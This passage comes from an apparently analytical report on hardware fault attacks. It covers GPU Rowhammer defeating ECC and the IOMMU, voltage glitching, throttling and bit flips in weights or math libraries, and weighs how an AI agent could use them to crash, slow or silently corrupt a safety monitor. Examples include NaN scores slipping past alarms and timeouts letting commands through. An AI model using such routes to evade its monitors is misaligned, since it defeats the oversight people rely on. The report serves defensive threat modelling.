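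The attack spread from the GPU to the host even though the IOMMU worked as designed. The IOMMU checks which host addresses the GPU may access, but not what the GPU writes there. The GPU's driver, the host software that controls the card, has to share some memory with the GPU to exchange messages with it. The driver runs with the operating system's privileges, and it treated the contents of that shared memory as valid. When the researchers corrupted those contents, the driver wrote to memory it should not have touched.

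NVIDIA could probably block this path by making the driver check what it reads, since the last step exploits an ordinary software weakness. Finding every such weakness in a large driver would be harder. If an agent could repeat the attack on the company's server, it would cause the kind of common-cause failure that makes extra copies of a monitor useless.

The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty. They also found two cloud providers, whose names they withheld, renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. NVIDIA was recommending that users turn ECC on, which was sound advice against every GPU attack known at the time.

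### GPUThor and the flip rate

In August 2026 the GPUHammer team, joined by Aditya Rajeev, published GPUThor, a method that gets past TRR far more effectively. They tested it on four Ampere workstation cards, all with GDDR6, spending a day on each of four banks per card. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte:

| Card | Memory | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte |
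| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX A4000 | 16 GB | 18,192 | about 73,000 |
| RTX A4500 | 20 GB | 18,756 | about 75,000 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | 94,389 | about 378,000 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 57,247 | about 114,000 |

The top figure is not far below Blacksmith's record for DDR4. The researchers describe it as up to 500 times the rate of GDDRHammer, but that compares the A5000 with an A6000 and uses the lower of the two GDDRHammer figures. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 150-fold, or nearer 60-fold if Hu and colleagues' figure of 2,000 flips per gigabyte is the right baseline. The increase over GPUHammer is larger. A better method raised the rate on the A6000 from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year.

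More flips also make an attack much faster, because most of the time in a page-table attack goes into finding a weak cell in a useful position. A complete attack on the A6000 took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor. On the other three cards, GPUThor took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes. All these runs had the IOMMU on and ECC off. The speed matters for an agent under observation because an operator has a fair chance of noticing a GPU program that does nothing useful for a day, but very little chance of reacting to one that finishes in a minute.

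### How ECC fails

Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped the earlier GPU attacks because their bit flips were too sparse. NVIDIA does not publish the code it uses, but Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they observed that it stores eight check bits for each group of 16 bytes (128 bits). The code corrects a single flipped bit in a group, so an attacker needs several flips in the same group.

The chance of several flips landing in the same group rises much faster than the flip rate. Suppose flips land at random, with an average of λ per group. When λ is small, about λ²/2 of the groups will contain two flips and about λ³/6 will contain three. A gigabyte has about 67 million groups. At 758 flips per gigabyte, λ is about 0.000011, and the expected number of double flips on an entire 48 GB card is about 0.2. At GPUThor's rate for the same card, λ is about 0.0017, and the expected number is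 about 4,700. Flips are 150 times as common at the higher rate, but double flips are more than 20,000 times as common and triple flips more than 3 million times.

The measured results fit the formula fairly well. For the four A5000 banks, which make up a quarter of a gigabyte, the formula predicts 266 double flips and 0.5 triple flips, and the researchers found 306 and 2. For the four A6000 banks, it predicts 49 double flips, and they found 53. Once flips were common enough, combinations that ECC cannot handle appeared by chance, so ECC did not need a special weakness to fail.

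Why three flips are worse than two takes a little more explanation. A small code of the same family, due to Richard Hamming (1950), has seven numbered positions and an eighth bit for an overall count. It makes three checks, each of which requires an even number of 1s:

- The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- The second covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- The third covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

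The first check counts as 1, the second as 2 and the third as 4, and adding the values of the failed checks gives the position of the flipped bit. For example, a flip at position 6 makes the second and third checks fail, and 2 + 4 = 6. The eighth bit is set so that the whole group has an even number of 1s. Counting the 1s again therefore shows whether an odd or even number of bits have flipped.

| Flipped positions | Position the checks give | Overall count | What the hardware does | Result |
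| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | odd | flips position 6 back | data correct |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | even | reports an uncorrectable error | damage detected |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7 | odd | flips position 7 | four wrong bits, no error reported |

With three flips, the checks give the same result as a single flip at position 7. The hardware then flips that bit, which was correct, and every check passes. Lin and colleagues observed the same failure on the A6000. The card recorded a triple flip as a corrected error and flipped a fourth bit, and the program continued with the wrong value.

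The inferred layout would have 136 bits in each group, including eight check bits. A code with eight check bits can repair every single flip and detect every double flip only if the group has at most 2⁷ = 128 bits, including the check bits. The researchers do not discuss this discrepancy. Either NVIDIA's layout differs a little from the inferred one, or some double flips are also treated as correctable.

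### GPUThor with ECC on

The key test was to run the attack with ECC enabled, which the researchers could do only on the A6000 in their own laboratory. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC.

In a day-long test on one bank, reported by The Hacker News in August, the A6000 had 11 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The version of the paper for the ACM CCS conference in November covers four banks, tested for about a day each, and reports 94 detected errors and still only one silent corruption. The random-scatter formula predicts about 0.03 triple flips across four banks of this card, so finding one was either luck or a sign that weak cells cluster. One event is too few to tell which.

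ECC still seems to be a useful alarm if the count is taken at face value. If an attacker caused flips blindly and each detected error ended the attempt, the chance of a silent corruption coming first would be 1 in 95, or about 1%. A detected error on these cards is also hard to miss, because it stops every program on the GPU and the card needs a reset before further use.

However, Lin and colleagues found a way to locate usable combinations of flips without triggering a detected error during the search. The 1% figure is thus closer to *r*, the random-fault term in the earlier bound, than to the worst behaviour an AI could find. The search took about four days on the A6000, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. Four days is a long time for the search to go unnoticed, because the card counts the single flips it corrects. An administrator who watched that counter might well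 see a spike, although the researchers warn that the count largely stops rising after a few thousand errors.

They also found that GPU programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the card detects an uncorrectable error, and can use the corrupted data during that time. With the IOMMU off, this was long enough to take over the host, which took less than one millisecond. The root access persisted after the GPU program that had obtained it crashed. For this route, the researchers assumed that a side channel had already revealed the address of a specific record in host memory. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions suitable for an attack, as was the silent corruption.

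Press accounts disagree about which attacks reached root under which protections. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), for instance, has GPUThor gaining root with ECC on all four cards. The researchers report that result for the A6000 alone:

| Attack | Card | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | A6000 | off | not tested | damage to another program's data on the GPU |
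| GDDRHammer | A6000 | off | off | read and write access to host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | off | off | root on the host |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | off | on | root on the host |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | off | on | page-table attack succeeds in about a minute |
| GPUThor, silent corruption | A6000 | on | on | root on the host |
| GPUThor, detected error | A6000 | on | off | root on the host |

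With both protections on, the only evidence for a complete takeover is one silent corruption on one card. The rarity of that result does not deserve much weight, because the formula predicts about three triple flips for a whole A6000 and nearly 50 for a whole A5000, and its estimates have so far been too low.

Crashing the card is much easier than controlling it. With ECC enabled on the A6000, the researchers caused about one detected error per hour. Assuming each recovery takes 0.3 hours, they estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service 22.7% of the time. After each detected error, the card also replaces the damaged row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and the card flags itself as defective after the ninth error, which happened within 18 hours.

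Whether a crash helps an AI agent depends on whether its model shares a card with the monitor. If it does, the crash stops both. If the model runs elsewhere and only the agent's code shares the card, the agent could crash the monitor and keep running, unless the company has set the agent to stop whenever the monitor stops responding.

### What the attackers started with

In all five studies, the researchers wrote and ran their own GPU code. Nobody has caused a bit flip just by sending text to a model running on normal inference software.

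The GPUThor team also had access that a confined agent would lack. While surveying the A6000 with ECC on, they read error locations from system logs and used administrator tools to keep the card from retiring damaged rows. The attack itself does not require that access, but it relies on what the researchers learned that way about how NVIDIA's error correction behaves. Their demonstration with ECC on also assumes that one customer has the card to itself, which makes the location of data easier to predict than it might be on a busy shared server.

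The GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach teams have published their code, and the GPUThor team based its own page-table attack on the GPUBreach code. The GPUThor team planned to publish its code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. An agent with access to the internet and a vulnerable card could adapt existing software, which would require much less expertise than the original research did.

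Unlike the researchers, an agent might also have to wait days for results while a monitor read its commands.

### The evidence on HBM

Most large data-centre GPUs use HBM, so the relevance of these results to the biggest AI systems depends largely on whether they carry over to HBM. The direct evidence so far suggests they do not. In GPUBreach, presented in May 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM. The GPUThor team then tested the A30, which has HBM2, and saw no bit flips. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reports no flips on cards with HBM2e.

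Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested HBM2 chips on a custom rig, and the GPUHammer paper puts the threshold for bit flips in such tests at around 20,000 activations. HBM2 cells are therefore only slightly more resistant than the GDDR6 cells in the GPUThor cards. A test rig sends commands directly to the memory, whereas a program on a GPU has to go through the caches and memory controller and get past the chip's built-in defences. Olgun and colleagues found that HBM2 also has one such defence, a form of TRR.

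The missing piece is a method for producing the disturbance from an ordinary GPU program, and it is hard to know how much weight to give its absence. The GPUThor researchers developed their method on Ampere-generation GDDR6 cards. It failed on the A30 and on several other GDDR cards, including the A10 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080, whose processor designs match those of the vulnerable workstation cards. Processor generation alone evidently does not determine whether the method works. The researchers suggest that the other cards may have different versions of TRR that require more sophisticated methods, or may not be vulnerable. The history of the A6000 is a reason for caution, because anyone who had judged it by GPUHammer's eight flips would have badly underestimated how vulnerable its memory was.

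Lin and colleagues report that the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU with HBM, and later server GPUs still use error correction of the same basic strength, so a triple flip could get past it in the same way. These GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder to crash other users' work. Nobody has produced such flips on them, although some coverage has suggested that GPUThor threatens the A100.

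HBM3 and GDDR7, found in newer GPUs, add error correction inside the memory chip, much as DDR5 did. Lin and colleagues expect this memory to remain vulnerable to multiple bit flips, but they did not test it. NVIDIA suggests in its security notice that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected. For now, an agent on an HBM machine could not simply adapt a published attack. It would have to find a method that works on this hardware itself, which leading experts have so far failed to do.

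## Laboratory experiments on voltage, power and heat

Even memory that never flips a bit will store a wrong number if the processor miscalculates it. This can happen when the processor's voltage is too low, its clock too fast or its temperature too high. Researchers have caused such errors from software on phones, Intel processors and GPUs, but they needed control of the operating system or its drivers. In other experiments, a program's activity alone caused errors, though only on kinds of chips that large AI models rarely run on.

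### Why a late signal gives a wrong answer

A processor's clock is a signal that rises and falls, often more than a billion times a second. Each time it rises, small storage circuits called flip-flops copy the bits at their inputs and hold them until the next rise. Between rises, the bits travel through chains of transistors that carry out one step of a calculation, and the result has to reach the next flip-flops in time. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give a condition that amounts to

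clock period ≥ flip-flop delay + path delay + setup time + *K*.

The path delay is the time a signal takes to travel through the slowest chain of transistors. The setup time is how long the result must hold steady before the clock rises. *K* is a constant that depends on the chip's design.

Suppose the clock rises every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the slowest path takes 800 and the other terms add up to 120. The result then arrives with 80 picoseconds to spare, but that margin can disappear in several ways:

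- A clock running 10% faster rises every 909 picoseconds, so the result is 11 picoseconds late.
- A lower voltage makes transistors switch more slowly. If the path takes 12% longer, or 896 picoseconds, the result is 16 picoseconds late.
- Heat usually slows transistors too, so a voltage that is safe on a cool chip may be too low on a hot one.

When the new bit is late, the flip-flop copies the old one. This causes an error only if the two bits differ, so the same voltage can corrupt one calculation but not the next. Extreme heat can also cause errors unrelated to timing. Oren Lab describes electrons in an overheated chip crossing the insulation in a transistor and turning a 1 into a 0.

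A timing fault may last only one clock cycle, but the program can store the wrong result and use it later. ECC memory doesn't detect this silent data corruption, because it calculates its check bits from the number it receives, which is already wrong.

### How a program's work lowers the voltage

The power that a chip spends on computing, called dynamic power, is

*P* = α*CV*²*f*,

where α is the share of the chip's circuits that switch in each clock cycle, *C* is their capacitance, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Cutting the voltage by 10% saves 19% of this power, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to run chips close to the lowest safe voltage. A chip also draws some static power whenever it is on. *Energy Calculus* (2026) puts an NVIDIA A100 at 40 to 60 watts when idle and 300 to 400 watts at full load.

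Software can set *V* and *f* only through power-management controls, which operating systems normally reserve for administrators. But every program affects α simply by running, and a busier chip draws more current. The voltage that reaches the transistors then falls by

*V*drop = *IR* + *L*·d*i*/d*t*.

In the first term, *I* is the current and *R* is the resistance of the wiring. In the second, *L* is the wiring's inductance, which opposes changes in current, and d*i*/d*t* is how fast the current changes.

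A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes, so a resistance of only 20 micro-ohms lowers the voltage by 25 millivolts, or about 3%. Sudden changes in current can lower it more. With an illustrative inductance of 10 picohenries, a rise of 500 amperes over a microsecond lowers the voltage by 5 millivolts. If the same rise takes 50 nanoseconds, the drop is 100 millivolts, or 12.5%. Real chips have nearby capacitors that supply bursts of current, so the actual drop would be smaller, but the calculation shows why an abrupt change in a program's activity can lower the voltage more than steady heavy use.

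### Attacks through voltage and clock controls

Designers pair each clock speed with a voltage high enough to support it. In 2017, Tang and colleagues showed that software could break this pairing on a Nexus 6 phone and cause errors inside TrustZone, a protected part of ARM processors that even the phone's operating system should not be able to interfere with. They extracted secret encryption keys and made TrustZone load code they had signed themselves. The second result suggests a risk for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to have GPUs check a proof before running a program, because a protected check gave the wrong result without any bug in its code. But the attack needed a malicious driver in the phone's kernel, so the attacker already controlled the operating system.

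*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues) and *V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) then demonstrated similar attacks on Intel processors. Both targeted SGX, an Intel feature that runs a program in an "enclave" whose contents nobody else on the machine, including its administrator, should be able to read or change. SGX checks data in memory for tampering, so a Rowhammer flip there only halts the system. The voltage attacks got past this check because they caused errors inside the processor, before the data reached memory.

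Murdock and colleagues recovered encryption keys and made bug-free enclave code access memory out of bounds. They could induce errors in multiplications but not additions, probably because multiplication has longer signal paths. This is a concern for AI because running a neural network consists largely of multiplications. Kenjar and colleagues produced wrong results without a crash, even though Intel processors have circuits for detecting hardware errors. They point out that the attack needs no software vulnerability and could work even if the victim's code were formally verified. Similarly, the seL4 proof does not rule out Rowhammer attacks.

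Both teams needed root access. If the agent in the opening example had root access to the company's server, it could edit the monitor directly and would have little reason to tamper with the voltage. For this reason, Murdock and colleagues saw no security threat on processors without SGX. The attack matters if the company has put its monitor in an enclave to protect it from an agent with root access, because a safety argument that relied on the enclave would then be wrong.

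The attack would still require a precise voltage, low enough to cause faults but not so low that the machine freezes. The right level depends on the clock speed and temperature, and it can differ between two processors of the same model. Kenjar and colleagues expected the early tests to crash a machine several times, so they ran them on a separate processor of the same kind, which an AI agent might not have.

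### Which controls vendors have closed

In December 2019, Intel released updates that locked the voltage to its default settings, as The Hacker News (2019) reported. A change to the startup firmware disabled the voltage interface, and an update to the processor's internal code let a remote user verify that the interface was off. This check matters for enclaves because the machine's owner might be the attacker. Tang and colleagues had earlier reported the phone attack to the vendors, who reproduced the fault and began work on fixes.

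Murdock and colleagues warned that Intel's fix might leave other routes open, and *PMFault* (2023) describes one, an attack on server processors through the management controller. This is a small separate computer on the main board that administrators use to look after the server. An attacker with root access could use it to cause errors in an SGX enclave or to raise the voltage enough to destroy the processor permanently. The problem is general enough to have its own category of security weakness, which covers products that let software control power and clocks without proper limits. MITRE's *TID-110*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, quotes this category.

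*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest experiment to an attack on an AI monitor. The researchers used software voltage and clock controls to disturb image-recognition networks on three NVIDIA GeForce cards, the MX230, GTX 1050 and GTX 1650. The attacker had no access to the victim's memory but controlled the GPU's driver, as the operator of a cloud server would. Containers (isolated software environments) on ordinary PCs stood in for the cloud's customers.

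When Qiu and colleagues induced faults at random moments, the accuracy of four networks on the GTX 1650 fell by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Faults aimed at the most sensitive calculations lowered accuracy by an average of 64.5 points across the three cards. In a further test, the team used faults to steer the output of a small network that reads handwritten digits, and 67.9% of attempts produced the specific wrong digit they wanted.

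However, they chose when to disturb the GPU by analysing the victim network in advance. An agent that had never seen the monitor's weights would have trouble doing this, and a large language model is a far more complicated target than a network that recognises ten digits. Longer or badly chosen disturbances tended to crash or freeze the GPU.

Intel's update does not protect GPUs. Qiu and colleagues recommend that the GPU's own hardware accept only safe combinations of voltage and clock speed. A rule in the driver would not be enough, because the attacker in their scenario controls the driver. Separate limits on voltage and clock speed would not be enough either, because values that are each permitted can be unsafe together. Anyone relying on a protected monitor would have to confirm that their GPU's hardware blocks unsafe combinations.

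### Faults from activity alone

An agent without root access would have to lower the voltage through its own activity. Researchers have done this on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Cloud companies rent them out for specialised work, and some proposals would let several customers share one chip. Their circuits would be separate but draw power through the same wiring.

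*Voltage drop-based fault attacks on FPGAs using valid bitstreams* (Gnad, Oboril and Tahoori, 2017) reports that a permitted design using only about 12% of an FPGA's logic crashed the chip within a few microseconds. The system did not work again until somebody switched the power off and on by hand. On a chip that combined an FPGA with a CPU, the CPU crashed too. However, the FPGAs in these tests always crashed before a correctly designed circuit gave a wrong answer.

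A year later, in *FPGAhammer*, Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori reported FPGAs that did give wrong answers first. A circuit in one part of the chip caused errors in a logically unconnected encryption circuit in another part, and the team recovered the secret key. The attack worked on three boards of the same model, though some were more vulnerable than others, and also on a second platform. The same researchers later studied such attacks between isolated users in more detail in *Remote and Stealthy Fault Attacks on Virtualized FPGAs*. The attacks required only permission to load a design onto part of the chip, not administrator rights over the power supply.

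Encryption is unusually well suited to this kind of attack because the attacker can request the same encryption repeatedly, discard the useless errors and work out the key from a few useful ones. To evade a monitor, the attacker must cause the right error just as the monitor reads the incriminating entry, and a failed attempt may itself be logged.

Disturbing a CPU from an FPGA is harder. In *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks*, Mahmoud, Hussein and colleagues used most of an FPGA's logic to lower the voltage of a CPU on the same chip by 20%, from 0.85 to 0.68 volts. Even then, the CPU made mistakes only when its clock ran at least 6% above its rated maximum. The team argued that a victim might choose such a speed for better performance, since the CPU ran correctly at even higher speeds when not under attack. Stopping the CPU was easier than making it miscalculate, and longer attacks tended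 to reset the whole board before any error appeared.

Amazon's cloud rejects the simplest power-wasting FPGA designs, according to Mahmoud and colleagues. Other designs get through, but they draw less power.

### Could activity alone disturb a GPU?

None of these experiments made a GPU miscalculate through activity alone. Qiu and colleagues controlled the GPU's voltage and clock. An earlier attack they cite, on encryption running on an AMD GPU, also relied on voltage-induced faults.

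The FPGA results probably overstate the danger to GPUs. An FPGA user can build circuits whose only purpose is to waste power, whereas a GPU user can only run instructions on circuits the manufacturer designed. The manufacturer can test the most demanding instructions it can find and set the voltage high enough to handle them. However, a GPU draws very large currents, and thousands of its arithmetic units can start work almost at once.

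Ordinary instructions can use up at least part of the safety margin between a CPU's normal voltage and the lowest voltage at which it still computes correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work in which researchers automatically generated programs that raise this minimum. A program would have to use up the whole margin to cause errors at the normal voltage. They also cite an experiment in which CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs exchanged hidden signals through a shared power supply. One chip's activity can therefore measurably affect another, but a measurable effect may be far too small to cause an error.

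The numbers a GPU works on also affect its power use. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and changed only the values in them. Power varied by up to 67%. Dynamic power depends on α, and some values produce a much smaller α than others because a wire that carries 0 twice in a row doesn't switch. The test used high-precision arithmetic common in scientific computing, so the range may be different for AI models.

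A model's inputs and outputs determine many of the numbers in its calculations, even when it cannot run code, and those numbers affect how much power the chip draws. But the effect on voltage is probably small. If the values alone raised a chip's power from 240 to 400 watts, an increase of 67%, the current at 0.8 volts would rise by 200 amperes. With a resistance of 20 micro-ohms, that would lower the voltage by another 4 millivolts, or 0.5% of the supply. A sudden jump in power could lower it more, but a model would have to produce the jump at the right instant through software that it did not write. Whether a model could control its own power draw at all is a separate question.

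### Power swings across a data centre

Training a large model causes much larger swings in power use. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that the GPUs in a training job work in step. They all calculate at close to full power, then all exchange results at close to idle power, and repeat. If 50,000 GPUs each drop by 500 watts at the same time, the total falls by 25 megawatts.

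In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the power swings repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Some power-station and grid equipment naturally oscillates at similar rates, so the swings could build up and damage a turbine shaft or destabilise the grid. The paper describes how a faulty generating unit in Florida set off grid oscillations in January 2019 with a driving force of about 200 megawatts. Those oscillations caused no serious disruption, but the synchronised power swings from a large training job could exceed 200 megawatts.

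Operators have several ways to smooth the load. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives GPUs dummy work during quiet periods. NVIDIA's GB200 can also keep its power above a set minimum. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%. They also recommend batteries in the server racks and a system that detects dangerous oscillations, slows the GPUs and, as a last resort, disconnects equipment.

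An AI system that ran a large training job might therefore be able to cause a power failure, but the power swings would be very unlikely to corrupt a particular monitor. A swing that lasts one second spans a billion cycles of a 1 GHz clock, so the voltage regulators beside each chip have time to adjust. An agent on one server would have even less influence, because the swings come from thousands of GPUs acting together. Running a trained model does not produce similar patterns across a facility, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

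### Heat, throttling and shutdown

When a chip gets too hot or draws too much power, its controller throttles it by lowering the clock speed and usually the voltage. Reducing both by 10% cuts dynamic power by about 27%, because dynamic power is proportional to *V*²*f*. If the chip keeps heating up, a temperature sensor can shut the device down. Oren Lab notes that an attacker can defeat a sensor by disconnecting it, but that takes a person with access to the device.

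These circuits protect the chip from damage but do not check its answers. They also allow the chip to exceed its limits briefly. Choukse and colleagues report that data-centre GPUs can exceed their rated power for around 50 milliseconds as long as the average over a second stays within the limit. Fifty milliseconds is tens of millions of clock cycles, so a power limit cannot rule out a short voltage drop. Protection against wrong answers comes from the margin in the supply voltage.

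Heat also makes DRAM cells leak charge faster, which leaves less for Rowhammer to remove before a bit flips. A hotter chip is not necessarily more vulnerable, however, because Rowhammer has several physical causes, and they may not all grow stronger with temperature. A Rowhammer test at one temperature is therefore weak evidence about vulnerability at another.

An agent could more easily use heat to slow a monitor than to corrupt it. Heavy work on a shared GPU could make the whole chip throttle, including the part running the monitor. If the company lets commands proceed when the monitor takes too long to reply, the agent could evade monitoring without causing a hardware fault.

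### Precision and access

The experiments that caused faults in a chosen calculation relied either on privileged control of voltage and clock or on custom circuits inside the same FPGA. Power swings and heat spread too widely and last too long to target a single decision by a monitor. I think an agent with ordinary permissions on a GPU server could realistically slow or stop the machine, but its ability to cause an error in a chosen calculation is still speculative. Rowhammer is the more serious concern for such an agent, at least on cards with GDDR6.

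A recent attack on an NVIDIA chip shows how much more an attacker can do with physical access to the hardware. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) describes a voltage fault on the GA100, the chip inside the A100. NVIDIA sells some versions of this chip with features disabled by blown electronic fuses, which nobody can practically restore. The fault let Kate blow more fuses, and blowing some of these removed restrictions. A cryptocurrency-mining card sold with 8 GB of usable memory became in effect an A100 with 80 GB, and it ran about 1.2 times as fast as the A100 that NVIDIA sells.

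Kate reported the flaw to NVIDIA before publishing. The result should worry anyone who wants chips to enforce rules against their owners, since an owner has physical access to the card and can try again after each failure. An AI agent would need a person's help to do the same. But software methods alone had already unlocked 64 GB on the same mining card, and an agent with enough access to the machine could try those itself.

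## What flipped bits do to monitoring models, logs and sandboxes

An agent that flipped bits in a monitor's memory would still need the flips to do something useful. Crashing the monitor may bring a human to the server, which would work against an agent trying to evade oversight. Researchers study the effects of wrong bits through fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose and measuring what happens. Most of them overwrite a value with software, so their results show what a fault would do but not how hard it is to induce.

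### One wrong bit in the number 0.5

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. An ordinary value equals

± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024),

where *e* and *f* are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. For 0.5, *e* is 14 (01110 in binary) and *f* is 0. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, use this number to show how much the position of a flip matters:

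| Bit that flips | New value |
| --- | --- |
| lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| sign bit | −0.5 |
| lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| top exponent bit | 32,768 |

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums. Suppose a sum has 4,000 terms, with every input equal to 1 and every weight equal to 0.5, so the total is 2,000. If one weight changes to 0.5005, the total changes by less than one part in a million. If that weight changes to 32,768 instead, its term is 16 times as large as all the others combined, and the result feeds into the next layer.

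Trained weights are usually smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. The same flip turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), a special value for undefined results. This damage requires a flip from 0 to 1, so a weak cell that flips only from 1 to 0 cannot cause it.

Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer can only range from −128 to 127, which limits the damage. When Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into language models in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, integers recovered best and bfloat16 worst, as these ranges suggest.

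### Random flips and chosen flips

Lin and colleagues' GPUHammer experiments showed the same contrast on real hardware, using Rowhammer to flip bits on a card with ECC off. They attacked five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. When a flip hit the top exponent bit of a weight, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the level of random guessing. Flips in the fraction bits changed every network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts at the top exponent bit were typically enough to ruin a network's accuracy.

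Lin and colleagues built on *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong and colleagues, 2019), which simulated such attacks. In those simulations, flipping one bit could remove up to 99% of a network's accuracy, and nearly half of the weights were vulnerable.

Random flips do much less harm on average. Huang and colleagues injected one flip per run into three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 sets of tasks. No average score fell by more than about 5 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a random flip in the weights of Microsoft's Phi lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 81.7% on average. The average would be the same if one run in 36 failed completely and the rest were unharmed, so individual runs may have differed widely. When the team flipped only the top exponent bit of numbers in the model's intermediate calculations, accuracy on the same questions fell to 62.8%.

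They also found that in long answers, a wrong weight tends to do more harm than a wrong intermediate result, because the model uses the weight again for every piece of text it produces. Errors in calculation matter most when the model produces its first piece of text. Faults at that stage lowered Phi's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions to 79.4%. If the company's monitor replies with only a score, that first piece may be the whole verdict.

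A model can keep working even after a very large number of random flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small language model with 8-bit weights, each flipping 3 bits in every 10,000. For a model of that size, this is probably around 200,000 flips per trial, at more than 20 times the density of the flips GPUThor caused on the A6000. The model failed badly in only 26 trials (5.2%). A model in a 16-bit format would probably fail badly at a similar density of flips, because about one flip in 16 would hit a top exponent bit.

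Flipping only a model's weights, however, does not test everything a GPU does. A GPU also calculates memory addresses, and a program that uses a wrong address often crashes. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, therefore injected faults into the individual GPU instructions that run a language model. A single random flip had no effect about 78% of the time, and most of the remaining flips caused crashes. The share of runs that went wrong rose from 21.7% with one flip to 85.6% with eight. That is close to the 85.9% expected if each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing trouble (1 − 0.783⁸), so the flips seem to have acted almost independently.

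An attacker who knows a model's weights can do far better than chance. In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues searched seven language models with up to 14 billion weights for single bit flips that would ruin the model while keeping the altered weight within its layer's normal range. A check for abnormally large weights would miss such a flip. They found between 7 and 62 of these bits in each bfloat16 model, depending on the test, and flipping one was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Qwen3-14B has about 237 billion bits of weights, of which they identified 40 as critical on one test. A random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in 6 billion attempts. Their search may have missed many more, but a chosen flip would still be far more likely than a random one to ruin the model.

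### Corrupting the code instead of the weights

Different models often rely on the same library of mathematical code, so one error in that code can ruin all of them. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, an earlier attack on CPUs, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Rowhammer to flip one bit in a shared library. Several image classifiers then did no better than guessing until the machine restarted. The attacker needed to share the machine's memory and know which library the victim used, but did not need to know any of the victim's weights.

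In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues altered one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, while it was in GPU memory. Accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% in all five classifiers they tested. The classifiers still returned valid category names, and their running time changed by less than 7%. An operator who checked only response time and output format would not have noticed the fault.

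The researchers rewrote the instruction using access they had gained by corrupting a page table, rather than flipping a bit in the library itself. The library contained more than 5,000 candidate instructions, and a day spent altering 1,000 random ones found none that damaged every network. A systematic search then took less than two hours, but it required repeatedly measuring a network's accuracy. An agent could run this search on its own copy of the software, but running it on the company's working monitor would cause many failed or strange results before the agent found the right instruction.

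### Three ways a monitor can fail

If the agent in the opening example damages its monitor, the monitor might crash, produce nonsense, or keep working except on cases the agent cares about.

A crash is the easiest failure to cause. It is also the easiest to notice, because suspicion scores stop arriving and the GPU's software usually records an error. Chai and colleagues used such records to trace more than 90% of the crashes in their experiments to specific causes, such as invalid addresses.

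Some of the models in *SBFA* scored 0% on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, so they had evidently stopped giving usable answers. A person reading such output from a monitor would see the problem at once, but a program that only extracts the monitor's score might not. For instance, if the score becomes NaN ("not a number"), the standard rules of computer arithmetic treat "the score is above 0.8" as false, so a program that raises an alarm only when the score is above 0.8 would let everything through.

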